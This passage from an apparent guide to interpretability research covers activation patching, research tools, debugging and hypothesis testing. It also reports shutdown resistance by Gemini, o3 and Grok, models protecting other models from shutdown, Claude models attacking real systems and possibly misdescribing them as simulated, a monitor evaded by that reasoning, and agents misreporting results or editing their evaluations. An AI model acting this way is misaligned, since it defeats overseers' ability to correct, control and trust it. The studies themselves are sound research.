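- **Corrupted run.** The researcher changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. The difference, still measured as "Mary" minus "John", is now −3.
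- **Patched run.** The model processes the corrupted sentence again, but a hook replaces one activation with its value from the clean run. Suppose the difference rises to 1.5.

The normalised score compares the improvement with the largest improvement one would expect:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.5 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. Scores can be negative or above 1. If the model can barely do the task, the denominator is close to zero and the score becomes meaningless, so researchers check the clean and corrupted runs before patching.

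Scores for different components needn't add up to 1, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that three quarters of the computation happens in that component. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Patching clean activations for either one into the corrupted run restores the answer, so both score 1. If the model needs both heads, patching only one achieves nothing, and both score 0. Some researchers instead patch corrupted activations into the clean run. In that case, heads that can replace each other seem not to matter, while heads that depend on each other both seem essential. Anyone comparing two papers therefore has to check which way each one patched.

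The corrupted sentence also determines what the experiment can find. Both versions mention two people and a gift. A component that detects this does the same thing in both runs and scores 0, even if the model can't do the task without it. TransformerLens therefore recommends trying several corrupted prompts and working out beforehand what each could reveal. Patching also can't show how the components it finds are connected, and it can produce its own interpretability illusions.

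### From 180 runs to one picture

A single patched run tests a single activation. To find out where the model keeps the relevant information, a researcher loops over every layer and every token position. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and TransformerLens used prompts of 15 tokens, so the loop takes 180 runs, which is a matter of seconds on a GPU. Each score sets the colour of one cell in a heat map, with layers down the side and tokens along the bottom. The picture looks roughly like this, with layers numbered from 0:

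| Patched at the input to | Second name ("John") | Last token ("to") | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 0–6 | near 1 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Layers 7–8 | falling | rising | near 0 |
| Layers 9–11 | near 0 | near 1 | near 0 |

It took more than one run to find where the model holds the information that determines the answer. In the early layers, that information is at the second name. Around layers 7 and 8, the model moves it to the last token, where it has to make its prediction.

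The scores are averages over eight prompts, for which TransformerLens measured a mean logit difference of 3.55 on the clean run and −3.55 on the corrupted one. The prompts come in mirrored pairs, with each name serving once as the right answer. This pairing cancels a bias in GPT-2 Small, which adds about 1 to the logit for "John" relative to "Mary" regardless of the sentence. The eight individual differences range from 1.72 to 5.77, so they are worth checking before trusting the mean.

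This brute-force approach would need 80,000 runs for a model with 80 layers and a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Researchers often use a shortcut called attribution patching instead. It estimates each score as the dot product of the change in the activation between the two runs and the gradient, which measures how sensitive the logit difference is to each coordinate of the activation. This takes only a few runs in total, but it assumes that the model responds linearly, so researchers need to check the largest estimates with real patches.

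### The circuit behind the example

The task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, which Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research published in 2022. According to TransformerLens's summary, they traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven categories, which together identify the names in the sentence, detect the repeated one and predict the other. S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 move information about the repeated name to the last token, and the heat map shows this shift. "Name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it.

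A researcher can find part of this circuit very quickly. In TransformerLens, direct logit attribution showed that two of the model's 144 heads, both in layer 9, contribute most of the push towards the correct name. It also showed that one head in layer 10 and another in layer 11 push strongly towards the wrong name, which would be hard to guess from the task.

The circuit describes how GPT-2 Small handles one kind of sentence. If a story mentions David a second time before Elizabeth gives something away, both names have appeared twice, so picking the unrepeated name no longer works. In a discussion under *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, the researchers report that such a prompt makes the right name less probable and the wrong one more probable. They also suspect that the circuit varies with meaning, since a bone could go to a dog but a kiss probably goes to a person.

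This work is now mainly history and training material. Nanda still recommends learning the techniques, but counts circuit-finding of this kind among the field's past fads. Researchers often didn't know what to do after finding a circuit, and the attention heads tended to be messier than their labels suggested.

### TransformerLens and nnsight in 2026

Nanda created TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic because he was frustrated with the public tools for looking inside models. For years the library contained its own version of every architecture, so support for new models lagged and any difference from the original was a possible bug. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a redesign in April that wraps the standard implementation from Hugging Face, the main public repository of models. TransformerLens's main rival, nnsight, reached version 0.8.4 in November.

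| | TransformerLens 3 | nnsight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| How to intervene | Attach functions to named hook points | Write ordinary Python in a "trace" block, as if the activation already existed |
| Models | About 9,000 language models in over 50 architecture families | Any model written in PyTorch |
| Names of internal points | The same for every architecture | Those in the model's own code |
| Models too big for the user's hardware | No remote service of its own | Can send the same code to a shared service |

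The shared service is the National Deep Inference Fabric, which *NNsight and NDIF* describes as a way for researchers to share GPUs and pretrained models. TransformerLens is convenient for running one experiment on many small models, because the hook names are the same across models. For an unusual architecture, or a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, nnsight is probably the better choice.

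Both have faster competitors. *vLLM Lens* reports running 8 to 44 times as fast as existing tools on a single GPU, though with less flexibility. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, reports over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's standard code on one large model. The extra speed matters a great deal to someone who wants a plot every few minutes from a frontier-sized model, but hardly at all for a 15-token prompt in GPT-2 Small.

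### Bugs that raise no error

Python stops with an error if a researcher's code refers to token 40 of a 15-token prompt, but code that refers to token 9 instead of token 10 still runs and produces a plot that looks normal.

TransformerLens makes this mistake easy because by default it puts an extra token at the start of every prompt, even for models trained without one. In "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", the second "John" is then at position 10, counting from 0. Someone who forgets the extra token will patch position 9, which is the comma. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the comma's activations are identical in both runs and the score is 0 at every layer. The researcher might conclude that the second name doesn't matter. The TransformerLens reference page *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* gives the start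 token as the usual cause of off-by-one errors.

| Bug | What happens | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra start token | Every position shifts by one | Print the tokens with their positions |
| Missing space | "Mary" and " Mary" are different tokens, so the score follows the wrong one | Check that the model ranks the expected answer highly |
| Prompts of unequal length | The "last token" of a shorter prompt is padding | Compare the lengths, or pad on the left |
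| Wrong chat format | The model still answers, only somewhat worse | Compare its benchmark score with the official one |
| Different weight processing | Old attribution code gives new numbers | Check that the contributions add up to the model's actual logit difference |
| Wrong index | `output[0]` selects one prompt instead of the whole batch | Print the shape of the activation |
| Leftover hook | An old intervention affects new runs | Rerun the clean prompt and compare with the first result |

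The weight-processing bug comes from a recent change in how TransformerLens loads models. Older versions simplified a model's weights on loading, for example by merging part of the normalisation into neighbouring layers. The new loading method leaves the weights unchanged unless the user asks for the old processing. The model's predictions are the same either way, but direct logit attribution code written for the old weights gives different results. In nnsight, `output[0]` is correct for modules that return several items with the activation first, but wrong for modules that return only the activation.

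Researchers can check activation patching code against results they know in advance. Patching a run with its own activations must change nothing. Positions before the altered word must score 0, apart from rounding. At the input to layer 0, the altered word must score exactly 1, because replacing its embedding turns the corrupted prompt back into the clean one. These checks take about a minute and catch several of the bugs in the table.

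The library itself may also be wrong. Lin compared interp-engine's outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models and found that several of the other tools gave incorrect outputs. A researcher with a surprising result can rerun the experiment in a second library, which is usually less work than searching for a bug.

### What the ARENA exercises train

ARENA teaches these skills through notebooks in which students fill in missing functions and run tests on them. Students build GPT-2 from scratch, learn to use hooks by studying induction heads, and reproduce the indirect object circuit with direct logit attribution and patching. According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, the circuit exercises are meant to show students what exploratory analysis looks like. ARENA spent only one week of its five-week programme in summer 2026 on transformers and interpretability, but the notebooks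 are free for anyone to work through more slowly.

*New ARENA material*, posted in February 2026, added eight sets of exercises that are closer to current research, each taking one or two days. Students train linear probes on true and false statements. They write code to build and prune an attribution graph before using the library that does it for them. They also build a simple investigator agent, a language model that holds long conversations with another model to draw out bad behaviour. In one exercise, students have to find out why a steering experiment failed.

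That last exercise is unusual, because most of the others have tests that show whether the code is right, and real research has none. The notebooks also come with working imports and models that load, so students get little practice with the dull problems that take up much of the first week of real research.

### AI assistants and the person learning to code

In September 2025, Nanda called it a mistake not to use language models as a core part of writing research code, and said they were partly why his own trainees had improved markedly. He made an exception for learning, saying that someone working through ARENA should use a chatbot only as a tutor and not paste in its code. For real projects, he preferred an editor that made it easy to read what the model had written, and kept more autonomous tools for first drafts and throwaway work. If a model had largely written a paper's key experiments,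 he advised re-implementing them by hand before publication.

He expected parts of this advice to become outdated quickly, and some of it has. ARENA used to tell students to work without coding assistants. *New ARENA material* now leans towards using them to finish the exercises faster, and writing out in full only the exercises that seem worth it. Toolmakers increasingly assume that an AI agent will write the code. nnsight comes with instructions for coding agents, and Lin expects people to use interp-engine through an agent.

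Writing code by hand still helps learners understand what an activation should look like. Without that knowledge, they won't notice the bugs in the table above, because those bugs don't produce errors.

### Agents that run the experiments

An agent can now choose and run experiments as well as write code on request. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the sort of work that Wang and colleagues had done by hand. It received the list of components in a known circuit and had to work out what each one did. It could use TransformerLens to inspect attention patterns, project activations onto the vocabulary and patch activations. In each round it read the latest results, proposed three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments, often with prompts it had written itself. On the indirect object task, for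 instance, it replaced the people with a company and a client to test whether an attention head depended on human names.

The team tested the agent on six published circuits, with GPT-5 judging whether its explanations matched the human ones. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each component, and its explanations were often close to the published ones. But a much simpler baseline did about as well. It gave the same model one fixed batch of results and asked for an explanation in a single pass.

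One possible reason is that the model had memorised some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect object circuit without giving it any data, it listed the individual heads and their roles. It had never mentioned recognising the task during the experiments. To test how much the agent relied on memory, they mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy barely changed until the shuffled share passed 70%, then fell sharply. The agent must therefore have been using the data to some extent, but its steady accuracy before that point could reflect either memory or skill at interpreting noisy results.

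The human answers weren't perfect either. One paper had labelled a head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent disagreed. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Grading the agent against the published finding would have counted its correct answer as an error.

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) avoided published circuits and tested newer models. Each of ten agents received a concept, such as Portuguese text or job advertisements, and had to find which of 131,072 SAE features in Gemma 2 9B best represented it. The agents wrote their own test sentences and saw which features responded. Tan and colleagues then scored the chosen feature on texts the agent hadn't seen and compared it with a reference feature that experts had selected.

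| Measure | Best agent | Expert's feature |
|---|---|---|
| Separates the concept from similar texts | 92.9 (Kimi K3) | 98.9 |
| Steers the model towards the concept | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) | 57.8 |
| Overall, including how strongly the feature responds | 65.8 (Kimi K3) | 85.6 |

The steering score is the gain over both the unsteered model and a random vector of the same length. The gap on this measure is large, but the comparison between agents and experts isn't quite fair, because the experts didn't have to search under the same conditions and the overall score partly measures closeness to the experts' choice. Scores rose with the agents' general ability (a rank correlation of 0.80), so later models will probably do better.

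The agents' logs are more informative than the averages. Claude Opus 5 was looking for a feature that represents cats and found one with an activation of 33 on sentences about cats. As a good human researcher would, it then tried "Copycat killer", which scored 44, and "Catalytic converter", which scored 25, and correctly concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat". On the Portuguese task, the same model wrote a sensible set of matched sentences but then submitted a feature with a higher activation on the English sentence (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8). GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms that had an activation of 70 on a medical history containing no symptoms, and called this activation negligible in its report.

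In both failures, the agent designed and ran a suitable test, and the result should have changed its conclusion. Testing more features didn't guarantee a better result either. Opus 5 tested about 80 candidate features per task and Kimi K3 tested only 32, but Kimi K3 did slightly better.

One promising way to give agents better access to a model's internals is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, reports that such tools have not yet given interpretability agents clear gains, and that some agents rely only on the model's behaviour.

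### What to delegate and what to check

Researchers can reasonably have AI agents write the hook functions, the plotting code and the loop over layers and positions, draft the first set of contrasting prompts, and screen thousands of candidate features. Agents do these tasks quickly, and most mistakes in them are easy to detect. Choosing the corrupted prompt and the metric needs more care, because an agent can run a badly chosen comparison without making any errors in the code.

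The agent's written summary is the least trustworthy part of its work. Anyone who looked at the raw activations for a minute would have noticed both the Portuguese and clinical mistakes, but a reader of GLM-5.2's report would have learned only that the response was negligible. *New ARENA material* also warns that agents left to improve their own code may alter the evaluation until the code passes. A person should therefore keep a copy of the evaluation that the agent can't edit, and use it to recheck the final result.

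Re-implementing a key experiment by hand, as Nanda advised, is still the most thorough check on the code, but it won't show whether the agent's explanation came from the data. To test that, a researcher can borrow the shuffling test from Haklay and colleagues by giving the agent scrambled results, without telling it they are scrambled, and seeing whether it reaches the same conclusion.

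## Forming hypotheses from messy evidence

Early in a project, most plots, transcripts and tables are confusing. A researcher who is good at forming hypotheses can turn that confusion into claims that an experiment could refute. Suppose a model tampers with a script that is about to switch it off. The hypothesis "the model wants to survive" is hard to test because it fits almost any later result. If the model complies next time, perhaps it was hiding that wish. A more useful hypothesis is that the model will tamper with the script even after finishing its work, which an experiment could refute in an afternoon.

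Inventing a plausible story is much easier than forming a hypothesis, and both people and language models do it fluently. A researcher can tell the two apart by trying to write down, before running an experiment, a result that would make them give up the claim.

### Four phases of a project

In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Nanda divides research into four phases. In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. In exploration, they aim only to gain information. Understanding begins once they have a specific hypothesis, and they look for evidence for and against it. In distillation, they reduce the findings to a few well-supported claims and communicate them.

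A researcher might start by asking what changes inside a language model when developers train it to chat. No single experiment could answer that. After enough exploration, the researcher might ask whether chat models store a summary of the user's message at the token that ends the user's turn, which can be tested. Most of the work is noticing that it's worth asking where a model stores information, and after that it's often easy to form a precise hypothesis.

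This is why, in Nanda's experience, exploration often takes more than half of a project. It probably takes less when someone extends a published result, because the earlier researchers have already found the question. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they are testing when they are still exploring. They expect to have a hypothesis and an obvious next step, and feel they are failing when they have neither. The phases also overlap. An odd result can show that a hypothesis was badly posed and send the researcher back to exploring, and researchers often notice that an experiment is missing only when they write up their results.

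### Habits for exploring

Researchers read raw data and model outputs first because summary statistics discard the details that suggest explanations. Someone who sees only a 16% failure rate can't tell that the model was trying to save its answers each time it failed. Varying the prompt is the quickest way to follow up such a clue. If a small change of wording removes the behaviour, the researcher has learned something about its cause in a minute or two, without studying the model's internals.

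Nanda recommends setting a five-minute timer and listing possible causes whenever something is puzzling. Before a test, he recommends doing the same for ways the hypothesis could be false. People get attached to their first explanation, and nothing in an ordinary working day prompts them to look for another. He also keeps a research log, with a separate document for the most interesting results, which makes it easier to connect findings made weeks apart. Later, the log also shows how many things the researcher tried before one looked interesting.

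The goal of exploration is to gain information, hence the advice to change approach after two hours without learning anything. Nanda thinks it is fine to drop the problem after two or three dead ends. Some people need the opposite advice, and *My Research Process* (2025) warns that someone who keeps switching will also learn nothing.

The least intuitive habit is to reserve most of the probability for explanations nobody has thought of yet. Textbook hypothesis testing can mislead researchers into thinking they can list every possibility. Suppose a researcher gives explanations A and B 20% each and keeps 60% for everything else. A new result had an 80% chance of occurring if A is true, 10% if B is true and, at a guess, 40% if the truth is something else. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the result, then rescales the products to add up to 100%. A rises to 38%,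 B falls to 5%, and the unlisted explanations keep 57%. A researcher who had considered only A and B, and thought them equally likely, would now be 89% sure of A. The 40% has to be a guess, but leaving out the unlisted explanations has the same effect as setting it to zero.

To design a test, Nanda tries to imagine that the hypothesis is true and works out what else would follow. The useful consequences are those that wouldn't also follow from the rival hypotheses.

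### Did Gemini resist being shut down?

Palisade Research reported that several models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. OpenAI's o3 did so often, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro less often. Many people took this as a sign of self-preservation. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind investigated the behaviour in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025).

In the team's version of the test, the model ran a command to get each new maths problem and had to submit all its answers at the end. On the third request, the model received a message that the next request would shut the machine down, so complying meant it could never submit its answers.

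Gemini might have failed to comply because of a survival drive, or because the user had given conflicting instructions, to finish the maths and to accept the shutdown, without saying which mattered more. The researchers read Gemini's reasoning just after the shutdown message. When they had warned it in advance to accept a shutdown and it didn't comply, it always wrote that it had to finish its task or at least avoid losing its progress. It also often wrote that the message might be part of the puzzle. A language model that sorted these passages found this doubt in 33% of the non-compliant episodes without an advance warning, and in 89% of the much smaller number with one.

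The team then changed one part of the situation after another and ran 1,000 episodes of each version.

| Version | Gemini complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warned that a shutdown might come, and told to allow it | 84% |
| Told that allowing the shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| Told this, and also that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
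| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

The 7% covers only the episodes in which Gemini immediately requested the next problem. The other 93% were not all sabotage, since the team also counted actions like looking around the file system or trying to submit early as non-compliance. The step from 84% to 100% combines two changes, because the clearer prompt also told Gemini to keep requesting problems. The researchers added that instruction after noticing that Gemini sometimes did nothing because it took that to be the way to accept a shutdown. No failures in 1,000 episodes is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

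The steady rise down the first three rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model with a mild wish to survive might also give it up when told firmly enough. One participant in a discussion under *Why Did My Model Do That* makes a similar point about a different case, in which o3 deliberately underperformed on a test. The participant points out that a gradual decline under ever clearer instructions fits both confusion and a hidden motive. The last two rows separate the explanations better. A strong survival drive should have appeared when the model faced replacement and persisted after the maths was finished, when the user's instructions no longer gave the model any reason to resist.

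### What the shutdown result leaves open

In Palisade's own follow-up, *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, the strongest prompt told models that allowing the shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction", yet OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. When DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than DeepMind's. That supports the claim that wording matters a great deal, but it also means that the 100% result came from one particular wording. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions, which is hard to explain by ambiguity. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. The models differed widely, and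 they obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most general rules.

Some readers objected to DeepMind's interpretation, not its data. One commenter argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths is doing what safety researchers fear, because being switched off gets in the way of almost any goal. In this view, a model that can work this out in each conversation doesn't need a lasting survival drive to be dangerous. A reply defending the study argued that a model that resists shutdown only to finish a task is much easier to control than one that protects itself whatever its task, since a developer can state in the prompt that shutdown comes first. The two disagree about how far such instructions will hold as models improve, and the experiment can't settle that.

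Another commenter said the warning was hardly ambiguous, since a person taking a maths quiz who has been told to hand over their pen on request doesn't hide it. Google DeepMind replied that an escape room is a better comparison, because a player who finds a key and hears that taking it will end the game may well assume that the real puzzle is getting around the announcement. This explanation fits what Gemini wrote, but it also weakens the reassuring half of the study, because a model that thinks the shutdown is part of a game may not treat a real one the same way.

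DeepMind concluded only that the environment was too confounded to be good evidence of a survival drive, which is a narrower and better-supported claim than "models have no survival drive". Other environments may still provide that evidence. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that Gemini 3 Flash disabled a mechanism for shutting down another model with which it had previously interacted positively. Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that their prompts didn't stress the importance of completing a task.

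### Why prompts were enough

DeepMind's interpretability team studied this behaviour without using the model's internals. The rival explanations made different predictions about what the model would do, so the team could compare them by changing the prompt and counting the results. The team got ideas for what to change from the model's written reasoning, which they didn't have to trust because the new prompts tested it. Prompts can also be used on models whose weights are secret. With the same clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 episodes, and an outside team couldn't have examined either model's activations.

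*Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* argues more generally that standard machine-learning methods are the better choice for problems people can readily detect from inputs and outputs. Some experimental evidence supports starting with prompts. In *Would This Change Your Answer*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds odd behaviour by language models and explains it by editing the prompt. They then asked AI agents to predict the results of those edits. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

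### When the model's own account is in doubt

Researchers can edit prompts to learn which information changes a model's behaviour. This is less useful for finding out whether the model internally represented a situation as real while writing that it was simulated. Anthropic faced this question after Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

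In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In July 2026 Anthropic described the incidents it had found as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to think their targets were simulated. By September Anthropic had changed its mind, and its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

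At least three hypotheses could explain why Mythos 5 wrote that the internet was simulated. It could have made an honest mistake, misread the evidence in a way that let it carry on, or represented the internet as real while writing the opposite. Anthropic first showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said the evidence was real at only 1% of its actions, called it part of the simulation at 72%, and ignored the question at 27%. This gap probably overstates the bias, because the copies had to answer a direct question and hadn't seen the original model being told it had no internet access, which gave it a legitimate reason to expect a simulation.

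Reruns from chosen points in the transcript were more informative. The researchers added signs that the network was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, roughly as often as before. If the model had been making an honest mistake, it should have gone ahead less often as the evidence grew. It stopped taking that route only when a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

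The same method gave a different answer for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. The belief that mattered was that it had permission. The model had written that the site was real, and adding more evidence of this barely changed how often it acted against the site (69% before, 67% after). A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a firmer note from the user cut it to zero.

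None of this shows what Mythos 5 represented when it wrote "simulated", so Anthropic used two tools on the model's activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a paragraph of text describing it. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word.

- At 234 actions, the model's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated. At 44 of them (19%), the NLA's description indicated that it was real, with nothing in the surrounding text to account for this.
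- In sentences that called the environment simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated in the template lens at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The model had written no such words.

Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and weakly suggestive that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. That seems right, because an NLA can make things up, and the 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often it produces such descriptions when a model has no doubts. The NLA also described some of the model's later answers as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was then writing an argument that its targets were simulated, so the description may only summarise the text. It was right to examine the internals, but most of the evidence against the honest-mistake explanation came from the reruns, and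 Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and follow-up answers more than either the internals or the reruns.

Taking a model's account at face value can have practical consequences. One of Anthropic's language-model monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half. Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately enabled internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

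### Patterns in noise

Open-ended exploration can turn up patterns that are due to chance. A researcher who makes 30 comparisons in a day, when no real effect exists in any of them, has a 79% chance of finding at least one that passes the usual 5% significance test. Following whatever looks interesting makes this worse, because flukes look interesting too. Anthropic's assessment runs this risk because its researchers applied many analyses to a handful of transcripts. For example, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13% of answers just after a dangerous action and 17% after other actions, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic treats it as only weakly suggestive.

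Nanda responds by holding exploration and testing to different standards. When researchers are exploring, he thinks they can spend an hour on a single prompt and believe something false for a while, provided new information keeps arriving to correct it. For testing, he wants numbers, and he wants any individual examples chosen at random, because researchers easily pick favourable ones without noticing. But he accepts one good example as enough for a claim that something exists at least once, as with the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found.

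Researchers need to use separate data for forming and testing a hypothesis, more than they need to do the two at separate times. The pattern that suggested a hypothesis can't also confirm it, but a fluke that passed a 5% significance test once has only a one-in-twenty chance of passing again on fresh data. The DeepMind team had worked out its clarified instructions by reading Gemini's reasoning, so the perfect score on Gemini could have reflected wording fitted to that model. Partly for this reason, the team ran the same instructions on o3 and o4-mini, which was a cleaner test.

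New samples don't help if the experiment is misleading. Another 1,000 episodes with the original instructions would have shown Gemini resisting shutdown again. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (2026), which draws on more than 20 test environments, warns that conflicting directives and accidental nudges are easy to overlook and can produce behaviour that only seems to reveal a motive.

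## Skepticism: how convincing explanations turn out wrong

An interpretability illusion is a result that seems to explain a model but doesn't support the claim drawn from it. It usually recurs when the experiment is rerun on new samples, because the method produces it. Skeptical researchers know how each of their methods can go wrong and which control experiment would expose the error.

General scientific caution isn't enough to catch these errors. Large samples, held-out data, blind rating and significance tests protect against chance and wishful thinking, but several of the illusions below passed checks of that kind. To detect them, a researcher had to know something specific about the method or the model, such as that three quarters of the dimensions inside a certain layer can't affect anything that comes after it. Researchers also can't check their methods against known answers, as a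 chemist does by testing an instrument on a sample of known composition, because nobody has a list of the true features of a language model.

Skeptical researchers also need to turn their doubts into experiments, because general distrust isn't much use on its own. For example, they can test the worry that SAEs might be finding artefacts by training an SAE on an untrained model.

### One neuron, several meanings

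The quickest way to guess what a neuron or feature represents is to read the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that this method can be badly misleading in BERT, an early language model from Google. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and picked out the sentences that most activated a neuron in the last layer, taking one neuron at a time.

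The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it began with a date and described an event. In the top sentences from a sample of novels, characters pulled out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Each dataset on its own would have suggested a simple explanation of the neuron.

Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether they were reading top sentences or random ones.

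| Sets of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% |

Random directions (the middle row) did just as well as BERT's neurons, so the results don't establish that the neurons encode concepts. Someone who compared only the top and bottom rows would conclude that they do. The annotated neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections.

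The main cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies its own region of the activation space. The ten sentences furthest out in any direction therefore tend to be neighbours that share a topic. Similarly, Italy's ten northernmost restaurants probably all serve dumplings and France's probably all serve mussels, but "north" doesn't mean dumplings or mussels.

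Some directions did mean something beyond one collection, but ten top sentences from one collection couldn't identify it. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent along a neuron's direction. This happened for 27% of word–neuron pairs in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages. For about 6% of pairs, the word's frequency rose in both collections or fell in both, compared with about 3% expected by chance if the collections had nothing in common.

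SAE features are usually easier to label than neurons, but their labels can fail in the same way. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined a feature in Gemma 2 9B with the automatic label "mentions of living rooms". The feature separated English sentences containing "living room" from others almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the same sentences, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Another feature, labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors", picked out Italian topics with an AUC of 0.989.

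Average scores can hide such problems. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a 2025 progress report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, warn that the usual average gives every feature equal weight, however often it is active. Suppose an SAE has 99 clear features, each active on one token in a thousand, and one incomprehensible feature active on half of all tokens. The SAE would score 99% for interpretability, but only about one in six of its activations would come from a clear feature.

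Researchers can guard against misleading examples by trying to prove the label wrong. They can test it on texts from several sources, translations, and near misses such as the "Copycat killer" sentence that Claude Opus 5 tried on its supposed cat feature. They can also read texts from the whole range of activations instead of only the top, and put some random directions through the same procedure.

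### An intervention that creates its own effect

Interventions can produce illusions too, though many researchers treat them as the remedy for weak correlational evidence. Subspace patching, a form of activation patching, copies only the part of an activation along a chosen direction, which should let a researcher locate a feature more precisely. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that subspace patching can also change a model's output through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

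Suppose an activation has coordinates (x, y). The x coordinate tracks a concept, and is −1 for some sentences and 1 for others, but no later part of the model uses it. The output equals y, which is 0 for every sentence. The activation therefore does not affect how the model handles the concept.

Now patch from a source sentence at (−1, 0) into a target sentence at (1, 0), along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The rule for subspace patching is

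patched = target + (source · v − target · v) v

The source's dot product with v is −1/√2 and the target's is 1/√2, so the difference is −√2. Multiplying v by −√2 gives (−1, −1), and adding that to the target gives (0, −1).

| Part of the activation patched | Result | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 0 |
| x only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| y only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal | (0, −1) | −1 |

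The diagonal patch changes the output even though patching the whole activation does nothing. It takes a difference that exists only in x and writes half of it into y, which produces a state that never occurs when the model runs normally. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like x causally disconnected and one like y dormant. If a negative y happens to affect later layers the way a change in the concept would, the researcher will think the diagonal represents the concept.

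This can easily happen in real models. An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity are disconnected. Researchers often find directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to look for any direction whose patch changes the output in the desired way, so it can find a diagonal one.

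Makelov and colleagues tried this on the indirect object task, in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence like "John gave the drink to" with "Mary". The model represents which of the two names came first. They used DAS to look for this information in the layer 8 MLP, where the original circuit study had found no significant contribution, and in the residual stream just after it. The score is the percentage by which a patch reduces the right name's average lead over the wrong name in the model's output. At 100% the lead is gone, and above that the wrong name is ahead on average.

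| Patch | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Direction found by DAS | 47% | 141% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 14% |

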